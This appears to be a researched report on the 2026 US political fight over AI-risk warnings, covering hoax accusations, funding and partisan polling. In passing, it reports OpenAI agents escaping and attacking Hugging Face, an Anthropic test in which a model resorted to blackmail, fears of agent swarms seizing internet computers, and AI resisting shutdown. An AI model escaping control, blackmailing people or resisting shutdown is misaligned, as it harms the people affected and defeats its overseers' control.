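Those figures depend on what counts as a conspiracy belief. One statement that Lin and colleagues wrote for the scale was that AI will surpass human intelligence and become capable of ruling people. Geoffrey Hinton might well agree with that statement, which involves no secret plot. A scale that includes fears about AI will correlate with anxiety about AI. Men and women both averaged above the midpoint, and people with graduate education scored higher than those who had only finished high school. These results are another reason to doubt that the scale identifies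 a gullible fringe.

Zhao and colleagues asked the reverse question, whether beliefs about AI make people more conspiratorial. In a survey of 300 Americans, those who thought AI could operate without human help held more AI conspiracy beliefs (r = 0.32). Those who thought AI's interests aligned with human interests held fewer (r = −0.19). Their views of AI's intelligence made no significant difference.

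In three later experiments, people read about an imaginary AI system. The descriptions varied in whether the system needed users' instructions and whether it served users' interests or the company's. Participants rated their agreement with conspiracy statements about the system on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings.

| System and participants | Needs instructions | Acts without them | Serves users | Serves the company |
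|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, 400 Americans | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| Banking chatbot, 400 Americans | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| Shopping app, 400 Americans and 397 Chinese | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

Independence and conflicting interests both raised conspiracy beliefs in every experiment, though the averages stayed below the midpoint of 4. These two features are also central to the argument that people may lose control of AI, so an accurate description of that risk might make conspiracy theories more believable to some listeners. But part of the effect could be sensible inference. One statement was that governments or corporations use the shopping app to collect personal information to control society. Someone who has just learned that the app puts its developers first has some reason to find that more plausible.

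None of these studies measured whether people read or watched conspiracy media, so they can't show whether Natural News makes its readers afraid of AI or attracts people who were already afraid of it.

### Why the same outlets call the danger a fraud

On 16 September 2026, two months after warning that AI would try to exterminate humanity, Adams published *The AI Doom PSYOP Has Already Failed* (2026). He now attributed the panic to the same institutions he believed had lied about COVID-19. Two days earlier, in the right-wing magazine The New American, Dragu had asked whether the warnings were an excuse for global control (*Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, 2026).

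Adams's two positions make more sense as judgements about who was giving the warning. In July he could present it as one researcher's challenge to powerful companies. By mid-September AI executives and national news programmes were repeating it, and an audience that distrusts institutions could fear the companies' products and still see their warnings as a trick. The two ideas can even support each other, because an elite that planned to use AI against the public would benefit from a story in which the AI acted alone. Zhao and colleagues' survey fits this explanation. Belief in plots by people using AI and belief in plots by AI itself correlated so strongly (r = 0.78) that the team treated them as one attitude.

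### How many people these outlets reach

There are no good figures for how many people encounter these theories or change their minds because of them. Greece Fact Check describes Adams's network as having more than 50 websites and a chatbot that his supporters trained on over 100,000 Natural News articles, but the number of websites doesn't show how many people read them. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) identified 11 examples of AI-generated content, some with millions of views, that fed conspiracy theories about government threats to privacy and freedom. The study describes their influence on attitudes as potential, and a view may last only a few seconds or come from someone who finds the content ridiculous.

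The clearest sign of harm so far is in local opposition to data centres. A Fortune reporter who follows opposition groups on Facebook found posts calling the centres "killing machines" and tools for "population control". The reporter wrote that in some groups such posts had begun to drown out the complaints residents were trying to publicise.

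## How warnings about AI came to be called a hoax

When Mike Adams called the AI panic a "psyop" on 16 September 2026, the hosts of a leading technology podcast had already made the same accusation, and President Trump had called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. All of this happened within about a week of one researcher's resignation. The accusers offered little new evidence and relied mostly on suspicions their audiences already held.

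### From a resignation to the president's posts

Jacob Coxon announced on Tuesday 8 September that he had left Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The first of his seven posts on X accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving" superintelligence, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026). Coxon also anticipated a common suspicion, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." Duncan (2026) quotes that line in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, an essay that is very critical of the community behind many such warnings.

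By 13 September the posts had 169 million views, according to paddo, 28 times as many as an OpenAI safety researcher's resignation had received earlier. PBS News Hour reported 70 million, presumably because the count was still rising. The number of people who read the warning was smaller than the number of views.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10%. His reply made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee and easier to claim that Anthropic wanted the publicity.

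The four technology investors who host the podcast *All-In* made a version of that claim on Friday 11 September. One of them, David Sacks, was Trump's AI adviser for his first year back in office and still has direct access to him. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that the hosts spent much of the episode describing the alarm as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. A second Axios article, *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), adds that they suggested it was a "psyop", or psychological operation, a military term for messages designed to manipulate people. They linked it to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI. Models that anyone can download compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, so a scare that led to restrictions on those models could help both companies. Sacks blamed what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a well-funded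 network that he said included former Biden officials.

Anthropic's chief executive joined the argument the next day. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that he had changed his mind about the speed of development partly because of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

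- Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. He said that pacing did not mean halting, and noted that Anthropic's earlier calls for regulation had drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Three rivals might agree on a danger because it is real or because they are forming a cartel. Amodei's second step would do little to reassure anyone who suspected a cartel, since he acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

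On Monday 14 September Trump published six posts about AI. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP news agency report, quotes him calling the fear of an AI takeover "even wilder than the RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX, or the Global Warming Scam". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". The same day Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the most widely used AI chips, interrupted a live interview at *All-In*'s conference in Los Angeles to take a call from Trump, who told the crowd over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

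The order of events suggests that *All-In* influenced the president, but does not prove it. Basu describes Trump as adding his own grievances to a story that his Silicon Valley allies were already telling. But Trump had called many things hoaxes without their help, and a White House spokesman told Axios that the president listened to a variety of experts.

Two days after the posts, the Justice Department reminded the public that anyone who acts for a foreign power, including at demonstrations, must register or risk up to five years in prison. *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors'* (Hampton, 2026), an article on the progressive site Raw Story, linked the notice to Trump's attacks on critics of AI. But the notice named nobody and did not mention AI or data centres.

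### How partisan sites retold the accusation

Conservative sites picked up different parts of Trump's posts. WorldNetDaily, which has a long record of publishing conspiracy theories, emphasised his grievances. Its headline that day said he had exposed the fears as "a scam no different than 'Russia collusion' and impeachment hoaxes". RedState emphasised China in the headline of Weiss (2026), *Trump: ‘Sick Conspiracy’ Against AI and Data Centers Only Helps China*. On PJ Media, Pinsker (2026), *Welcome to the Age of Psyops*, grouped "AI doomerism" with the presidential ambitions of Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor. Readers of these sites could learn who was supposedly behind the warning without learning why anyone expected to lose control of AI.

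HotAir, one of the right-leaning sites that dominated Allaham and colleagues' sample, circulated the fullest argument that somebody had staged the panic. Welborn (2026), in *Who’s Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, reposted an editorial from the site Issues & Insights. The editorial argued that in public relations "there are no accidents", so a sudden panic "can't be organic". It then listed older warnings, from the 2023 statement on extinction to Stephen Hawking and the novel *Dune*. The list shows that the fear existed before September, but it doesn't explain why a warning that had circulated for years suddenly reached so many people.

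*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) offers a better explanation. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says the Hugging Face incident and a run of AI breakthroughs in mathematics had dried the ground by the time Coxon resigned. Lambert has no stake in defending Coxon's forecast, since he considers human extinction from AI too unlikely to be worth discussing.

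Lambert also found some planning. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting. Lambert suspected, without proof, that Coxon had also told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to spread the news. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had appeared on Glenn Beck's show, was on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert concluded that this was "opportunistic media coordination" and not a mass political campaign, chiefly because nobody involved seems to have known how widely the posts, which drew 169 million views, would spread.

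Some conservative critics were closer to Amodei's position than their language suggested. In October HotAir reposted an article by Jordan Schachtel under the headline *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist* (Welborn, 2026). Schachtel divides the debate into doomers and people "grounded in reality". But he says the realists also want AI tested, monitored and sometimes restricted if engineers are not confident in their controls. Amodei was asking for much the same thing. Readers who knew only the labels would probably have assumed the camps disagreed about whether to test AI at all.

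Left-leaning sites also spread Trump's posts, covering them as a story about Trump. Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) is typical. Basu reports that people inside AI companies feared this would turn warnings about catastrophe into a sign of opposition to the president.

### The older parts of the accusation

Trump supplied the word "hoax", which Basu notes he had already applied to the Russia investigation, his impeachments, the Epstein files and complaints about the cost of living. Supporters who accepted those earlier claims could understand the new one without learning anything about AI. The comparison with climate change also gave them a familiar villain, the expert who predicts disaster to gain power.

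The China argument was also in place before Coxon resigned. On 31 August, *Trump Tears Into Data Center Skeptics* (Christoph, 2026) reported Trump's claim that China was delighted by American opposition to data centres. Two weeks later, Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said that only China was happy about it. He was grouping neighbours worried about electricity bills with researchers worried about extinction, although many of the neighbours had probably never heard of Coxon. China would benefit if America alone slowed down, a problem that Amodei's third step was meant to address.

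People who called AI warnings a hoax could blame a named network, effective altruism. In September the White House reposted a message from a Pentagon account calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism", which presented the philanthropic movement as competing with loyalty to America.

The accusation of regulatory capture came from the technology investors. On 31 July the All-In hosts were already debating whether a letter from within the AI industry calling for slower development was sincere or an attempt at capture (*Chip Stocks Crash, $20B Fund Margin Called, Frontier Labs*, 2026). But this accusation fits badly with what Trump said. He asked why AI companies would want regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", whereas the theory of capture assumes that Anthropic would profit from the same regulation.

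Trump's question has an answer that involves no plot. A company that slows down alone loses customers to competitors that don't. A rule that binds every company removes that penalty, so an executive who is afraid of the technology might want the rule even if it costs the company money. This is Amodei's argument about a "race to the bottom". The same rule would also suit a company that is ahead and wants to stay there, and it is impossible to tell from the argument alone which motive is at work.

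### What 10,000 posts reveal about coordination

Supporters of AI safety soon accused their critics of running a campaign of their own. The most detailed case is Johnston (2026), *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published on 25 September in the newsletter Model Republic. Tyler Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. Johnston then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Another targeted METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, probably because Amodei's essay had named it as a possible evaluator.

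Versions of these arguments had long circulated, but each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced much of the activity to overlapping groups of accounts with links to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives. They included *All-In*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the advocacy groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. Commentators with no known industry ties, including Mike Adams and a few on the left, also posted heavily.

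Johnston searched for accounts that promoted the backlash, so the analysis can show who was prominent among those accounts but not what share of all scepticism about AI risk came from people with industry links. A similar search for posts praising Coxon would no doubt find staff of AI safety nonprofits among the busiest accounts, but that would not make everyone else who praised Coxon part of a campaign.

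The timing is even weaker evidence. The number of posts would have jumped on 9 September whether an organiser had told dozens of people to attack AI safety that day or those people had read the same news and reacted independently. Evidence of payments, shared drafts, instructions or identical wording posted within minutes could distinguish the two. Because advocacy groups pay staff to spread their message, the institutional links make some coordination among those groups likely, but they don't show that one organiser directed the whole backlash.

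Johnston is also a participant in the dispute, having founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies. The article describes the surge of concern after Coxon's resignation with obvious approval. But Johnston concedes that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and deserve scepticism, and concludes that the charge of running a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". That conclusion is fair, but the existence of two campaigns doesn't show that either side is right about AI.

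### The money on both sides

For about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade governments, universities and other elite institutions to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes their more recent efforts to reach the public through online creators. Videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had drawn just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit whose petition Beck promoted, has funded 30 such projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

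The money sometimes comes with conditions. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks on the understanding that 60% of their content in that period would concern AI's effects on society, a category that includes jobs as well as extinction. Creators who are paid don't necessarily believe the warnings. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

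Critics have a better complaint about some donors' financial interests. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, are among the AI safety movement's most influential funders, and both invested early in Anthropic. They could therefore benefit from rules that hurt Anthropic's competitors. Kokotajlo, who has no wish to discredit warnings about AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many in the movement risked being "too cozy" with AI companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

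On the other side, super PACs (political groups that can raise unlimited sums) call safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that favour Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer names Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump as backers. Altman, who responded favourably to Amodei, therefore also heads a company linked to the opposing campaign. Sacks has endorsed a midterm operation worth more than $100 million to advance Trump's AI agenda. The totals can't show which side spends more, because the donors' hundreds of millions cover a decade and include research as well as messaging.

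Industry figures also have influence beyond their spending. After Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in May, the White House considered a 90-day government review of the most advanced models before release. Sacks and industry leaders argued that three months was a very long time in AI, and Trump weakened the plan. Sacks now co-chairs the president's science council, whose members include Andreessen, Zuckerberg and a second *All-In* host, David Friedberg.

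None of this settles whether the warnings are true. American car insurers pay for an institute that crash-tests cars, and they profit when safer cars lead to smaller claims. The institute's finding that a particular car protects its driver badly can still be correct, and its tests are trustworthy because other people can check them, for example by inspecting the wrecked car. Tobacco companies also paid for research and used it to mislead smokers for decades, but their claims failed when other people checked them.

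Parts of the AI warning can be checked in this way. OpenAI itself reported that its agents had escaped and attacked another company, even though reporting this was hardly in its commercial interest. A forecast that AI could kill everyone by 2030 can't be checked in advance, so listeners have to rely more on the forecaster's judgement and have more reason to ask who pays the forecaster. A conflict of interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast false.

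Donors can distort warnings about AI, and so can the pursuit of views. Drew Spartz, who runs an AI safety channel on YouTube, made a video about Anthropic's blackmail test. It flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper. It then drew 10 million views.

### The left-wing case that extinction talk is hype or ideology

Many critics on the left also distrust the warnings, but most want more control over AI companies, whereas Trump wants less. Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit site on technology and democracy, published two essays taking this left-wing position on 17 September.

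In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Anthropic was leading the race that Amodei wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that its products could address a market worth $30 trillion. Karpf concludes that companies should not police themselves. His argument is much harder to rebut than a claim about a psyop because it doesn't depend on anybody lying.

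In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Nathalie Maréchal (2026) points out that the rocket company SpaceX sold itself to investors partly on the claim that machines surpassing human intelligence were close. Maréchal calls this hype, but traces it to sincere beliefs that critics label TESCREAL. The acronym, coined by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a leading moral priority. According to Maréchal, the believers want a world in which they no longer need other people's labour or consent.

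Accusing people who warn about AI of hype requires different evidence from accusing them of ideology. Hype means exaggerating a danger to impress investors without believing the claim, whereas an ideologue believes it too strongly. The accusation of hype is the weaker one. Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars when he left, and AFP reported that the alarm of mid-September sent stock markets down. Warnings that lower share prices are a poor way to impress investors, although Anthropic's own shares were not yet on the market.

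In *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, written for the Reactionary Politics Research Network, a group of academics, Wallens (2026) asks why companies that expect extinction don't shut their systems down, and how machines would kill everyone. Both are good questions. Amodei answers the first by saying that abstaining would leave the technology to authoritarian governments. Listeners may find that self-serving, but a company that goes on building AI hasn't shown that AI is safe, any more than an oil executive who goes on drilling has refuted climate change. On the second, his essay describes how a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet, but that example stops well short of extinction, so the question still needs an answer.

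Diana Wallens also argues that the ideas behind the warnings descend from 20th-century eugenics. If so, that is a good reason not to let people who hold those ideas decide alone what kind of future AI should serve. But whether an AI system will resist being shut down depends on how the system behaves, regardless of who first worried about it.

Josh Marshall, the founder of the liberal news site Talking Points Memo, changed emphasis within two days. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published there on 6 October, he found it bizarre that the industry called AI essential and inevitable while warning that it might exterminate everyone within a few years. He noted that effective altruists, longtermists and "rationalists" (an online community, closely tied to Yudkowsky, that tries to reason more clearly) were common among both AI's developers and the people warning about it.

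In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, Marshall accepted a friend's objection that strange believers could still be right, but said he had trouble finding anybody to trust. The friend had recommended a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the American government. Marshall thought its main recommendations were sensible, including that AI should be shown to be safe before release and that public institutions should have a say. But its footnotes led overwhelmingly to Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others in the same circle. He was right to worry, because papers that all rest on one group's assumptions don't independently confirm each other.

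Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist blogger, is one of the people Marshall distrusts, but much of the evidence in his *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) comes from outside that circle. It includes a 2024 survey, led by Katja Grace, of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. These figures are guesses, and people already worried about the subject may have been more likely to answer, but the survey does show that the concern extends far beyond AI companies and their donors. The results are also compatible with The Philadelphia Inquirer's statement that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, since a 10% chance at some unspecified date is not an imminent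 danger.

Alexander also shows that Amodei was discussing the risk with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. This is strong evidence against the idea that Amodei invented the fear to sell Anthropic's products, but it does not address Karpf's argument, because Amodei could have sincerely held the belief for 13 years and still prefer the version of it that suits his company. Alexander overstates his case in places. He says that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, had ties to a major AI company, just after noting that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak out.

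### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Left-wing critics of these warnings often argue that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing, and Marcus made the same argument on Fox News. Researchers can test this claim.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, a 2025 *PNAS* paper by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

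The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which had concerned them much more from the start. Similarly, research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who promote AI safety, found that existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI.

The experiments measured what people said after reading a few headlines, but September 2026 brought weeks of alarming coverage. That could have a different effect, though not necessarily the one critics expect. Polling that Johnston cites suggests that the salience of AI rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year. People who start paying attention to AI because of Coxon may also notice its effects on jobs or privacy.

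Distraction is more plausible in institutions, and the narrower 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* may be an example. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that heavy funding of the opposing camps had polarised the field. Hickok said policymakers now saw AI safety as something to embrace or resist, when AI's effects on civil rights needed more of their attention.

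## How far Republicans and Democrats have moved apart on AI

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. By September 2026, when President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, Democrats were the more worried party, and the partisan gap exceeded 20 points on some questions. In most polls, majorities in both parties still want rules for AI, so whether the parties have moved apart depends heavily on what pollsters ask.

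### Feelings about AI

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) breaks down the answers by party. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* covers whether people are confident that AI will act in the public interest. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks whether people view AI favourably, and *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports its September results.

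*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), by the commercial pollster YouGov, uses a poll for The Economist to report how many people consider AI's risks very serious. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares ideological groups instead of parties.

| Question | Date | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
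| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2021 | about 46% | 31% | Anderson and Bishop |
| Same | 2023 | 59% | 46% | Anderson and Bishop |
| Same | June 2025 | 50% | 51% | Anderson and Bishop |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | 45% of conservatives | 42% of liberals | YouGov |
| Same | 2026 | 44% of conservatives | 61% of liberals | YouGov |
| AI's risks are "very serious" | 18–21 September 2026 | 29% | 53% | YouGov |
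| Confident that AI will act in the public interest | Late 2024 | 45% | 56% | Rutgers |
| Same | July 2026 | 56% | 44% | Rutgers |
| Favourable view of AI | September 2026 | 50% of Trump voters | 39% of Harris voters | Boudreau |

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more concerned about AI than Democrats. Republican concern then fell while Democratic concern rose, and Pew's 2025 poll found no gap because it was taken as the two trends crossed. Tech Brew (2025) called the result "a rare consensus", but the other questions in the table suggest that the trends continued.

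National totals hide this kind of change. In Pew's series the share of all adults who are more concerned than excited jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, including in the June 2026 survey published by Pew Research Center (2026). Someone who saw only those totals would conclude that opinion had frozen. The Rutgers researchers likewise found total confidence in AI almost unchanged at 46% while the parties swapped places. (They recruited people through an online market-research company and not by random sampling, so their exact percentages deserve less trust than Pew's.)

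The gap between liberals and conservatives over whether AI will end humanity opened almost entirely because liberals became much more worried. Conservatives as a group were about as worried as they had been in 2023, despite several years of warnings from Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck and mockery from the tech right. The warnings and the mockery may each have persuaded some people and cancelled each other out.

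The 24-point gap counts only people who called the risks "very serious", so a Republican who thinks they are fairly serious isn't counted. Democrats are more alarmed, but the gap doesn't mean that most Republicans see no danger.

Opinions of AI companies have also split along party lines. The Washington Times (2026), a conservative newspaper, reports partisan gaps in the Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of 100 prominent brands. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also came to score higher among Republicans. Anthropic entered the ranking in 2026, the year the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and had a gap of only 1 point.

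The newspaper's claim that Democrats had almost no favourable view of such companies is stronger than the poll supports. In the same poll, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

Trump's return to office could explain the reversal, since people tend to think better of a technology when their own president promotes it, and several AI executives became prominent allies of his. The timing fits the Rutgers figures well but the Pew figures less well, because Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president and ChatGPT was released. Democrats are also more worried about their own work. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, half of employed Democrats worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 32% of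 employed Republicans.

### Support for rules

Partisan gaps are usually smaller on questions about regulation, if the questions don't mention a politician. The table below adds four polls. Gallup worked on one with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a foundation concerned with America's technological rivalry with China. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports the survey of 1,330 citizens that also asked about jobs. Napolitan News Service (2026) published a poll by Scott Rasmussen of 1,000 registered voters. The fourth, *Trump and AI* (2026), is a one-page set of results from 1,007 likely voters.

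| Question | Date | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 2025 | 79% | 88% | Gallup |
| Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | February–March 2026 | 53% | 77% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Light regulation is a bigger risk than strict rules that might let China lead | 9–10 March 2026 | 48% | 42% | Napolitan News Service |
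| AI should be strictly regulated | July 2026 | 57% | 62% | Rutgers |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 15–16 September 2026 | 73% | 80% | *Trump and AI* |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | March 2025 | 54% | 36% | Anderson and Bishop |
| Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | February–March 2026 | 8% | 73% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

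Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. AP-NORC (2026), a research centre run by The Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September, with a margin of error of 4.7 points for Republicans and 4.3 for Democrats. A difference between the parties would have to exceed about 6 points before anyone could be confident it was real.

The last row is the source of the common claim that AI regulation is the least polarised issue in American politics. The Annenberg researchers asked whether Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. The partisan gap was smallest on AI regulation, but it was still 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. A question that names two presidential candidates mostly measures loyalty to them. A more informative result is that 22% of Democrats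 and 22% of Republicans thought Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, while only 7% and 6% thought so about immigration. In early 2026, many voters did not yet associate AI regulation with a party.

People can disagree about how dangerous AI is and still agree that it needs rules. In the Annenberg survey, even among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative effect.

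The agreement is also partly verbal, since supporters of the two parties may have different dangers in mind when they put "safety" first. They also disagree about whom to trust to enforce any law. Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, more than trusted their own country. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the federal government could regulate AI effectively. So a Democrat might tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules and then oppose a bill that let Trump's officials write them. On the "too little" question, agreeing implies criticism of the government of the day, which may explain why Republicans were 24 points less likely than Democrats to agree.

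### Whether ideology predicts what people want

The strongest evidence that attitudes to regulation cut across ideology comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the survey study that found elites less inclined to put safety first. It surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical policies whose features varied. A policy aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one aimed at innovation. That was about four times the effect of giving authority to governments instead of companies, or of acting internationally instead of nationally.

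People's position on a left-right scale made no significant difference to which policies they preferred or whether they thought AI needed regulation. Their views depended on how risky and unpredictable they thought AI was, and how much they expected it to affect them.

This finding is only partly reassuring for advocates of regulation. The ideology result pools seven countries in which "left" and "right" mean different things, and a left-right scale does not measure loyalty to the Republican or Democratic Party. The survey also predates the arguments of September 2026. If people want safety rules because they see AI as risky, falling concern among Republicans could eventually reduce their support for such rules, even though ideology has no direct effect.

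Other research is mixed. Clearer Thinking, a project that builds psychological tools, examined 16 worries about AI and found no statistically significant relationship between politics and overall concern, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. In Britain, however, Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people with right-wing views were more positive about the benefits of a range of AI applications.

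### How wording and sponsors change the answer

The poll in which 73% of Republicans put safety before innovation is popular with people who want regulation, but *Trump and AI*, which reports it, names neither the pollster nor the sponsor. Its layout and description of the sample closely match those of AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) and Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025). Both organisations campaign on AI policy. The resemblance suggests that the same firm may have conducted all three polls, but it doesn't prove that or show who paid for this one.

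The question asked people what they prioritised most on AI, with safety, innovation and not sure as the possible answers. It is easy to choose "safety" when doing so requires giving nothing up. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of likely voters want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. That wording is similarly attractive, since few people would say they oppose an off switch.

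Still, sponsors with very different interests have found much the same thing, and their agreement is much better evidence than any one of their polls. In a Gallup poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants America to stay ahead of China, four-fifths of Americans accepted safety rules even if they slowed development. Fox News uses a Democratic and a Republican firm together, and Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that 77% of voters in its May poll thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

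Support for a pause weakens when a question offers an appealing alternative. A CNBC poll from October, reported in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), asked whether companies should pause advanced AI or keep developing it while Congress worked on regulations. Among MAGA supporters, 55% wanted development to continue and 27% wanted a pause. Many of the 55% may also want safety first, since the option they chose included work on regulations.

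Mentioning China did not have a similar effect in the Napolitan poll, even on Republicans. They were slightly more likely than Democrats to consider light regulation the bigger risk, although the question included a warning that strict rules could give China the lead. Almost a quarter of all voters were unsure, which is understandable given how complicated the question was. Politico's *Poll* (2026), an article about a May survey, reports that job losses and the threat from China divided Republicans over Trump's AI agenda. It quotes Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's own AI Action Plan, as saying that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that having no regulation is best.

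The partisan gap on data centres can change a lot with the wording of the question. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) reports that in a New York Times and Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters, 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building data centres to power AI, a gap of 28 points. When Navigator asked in the same month about a data centre in the respondent's own community, 63% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans were opposed, a gap of 10 points. People asked about their own community may think more about their electricity bill and the view from their home than about taking a side in a national argument.

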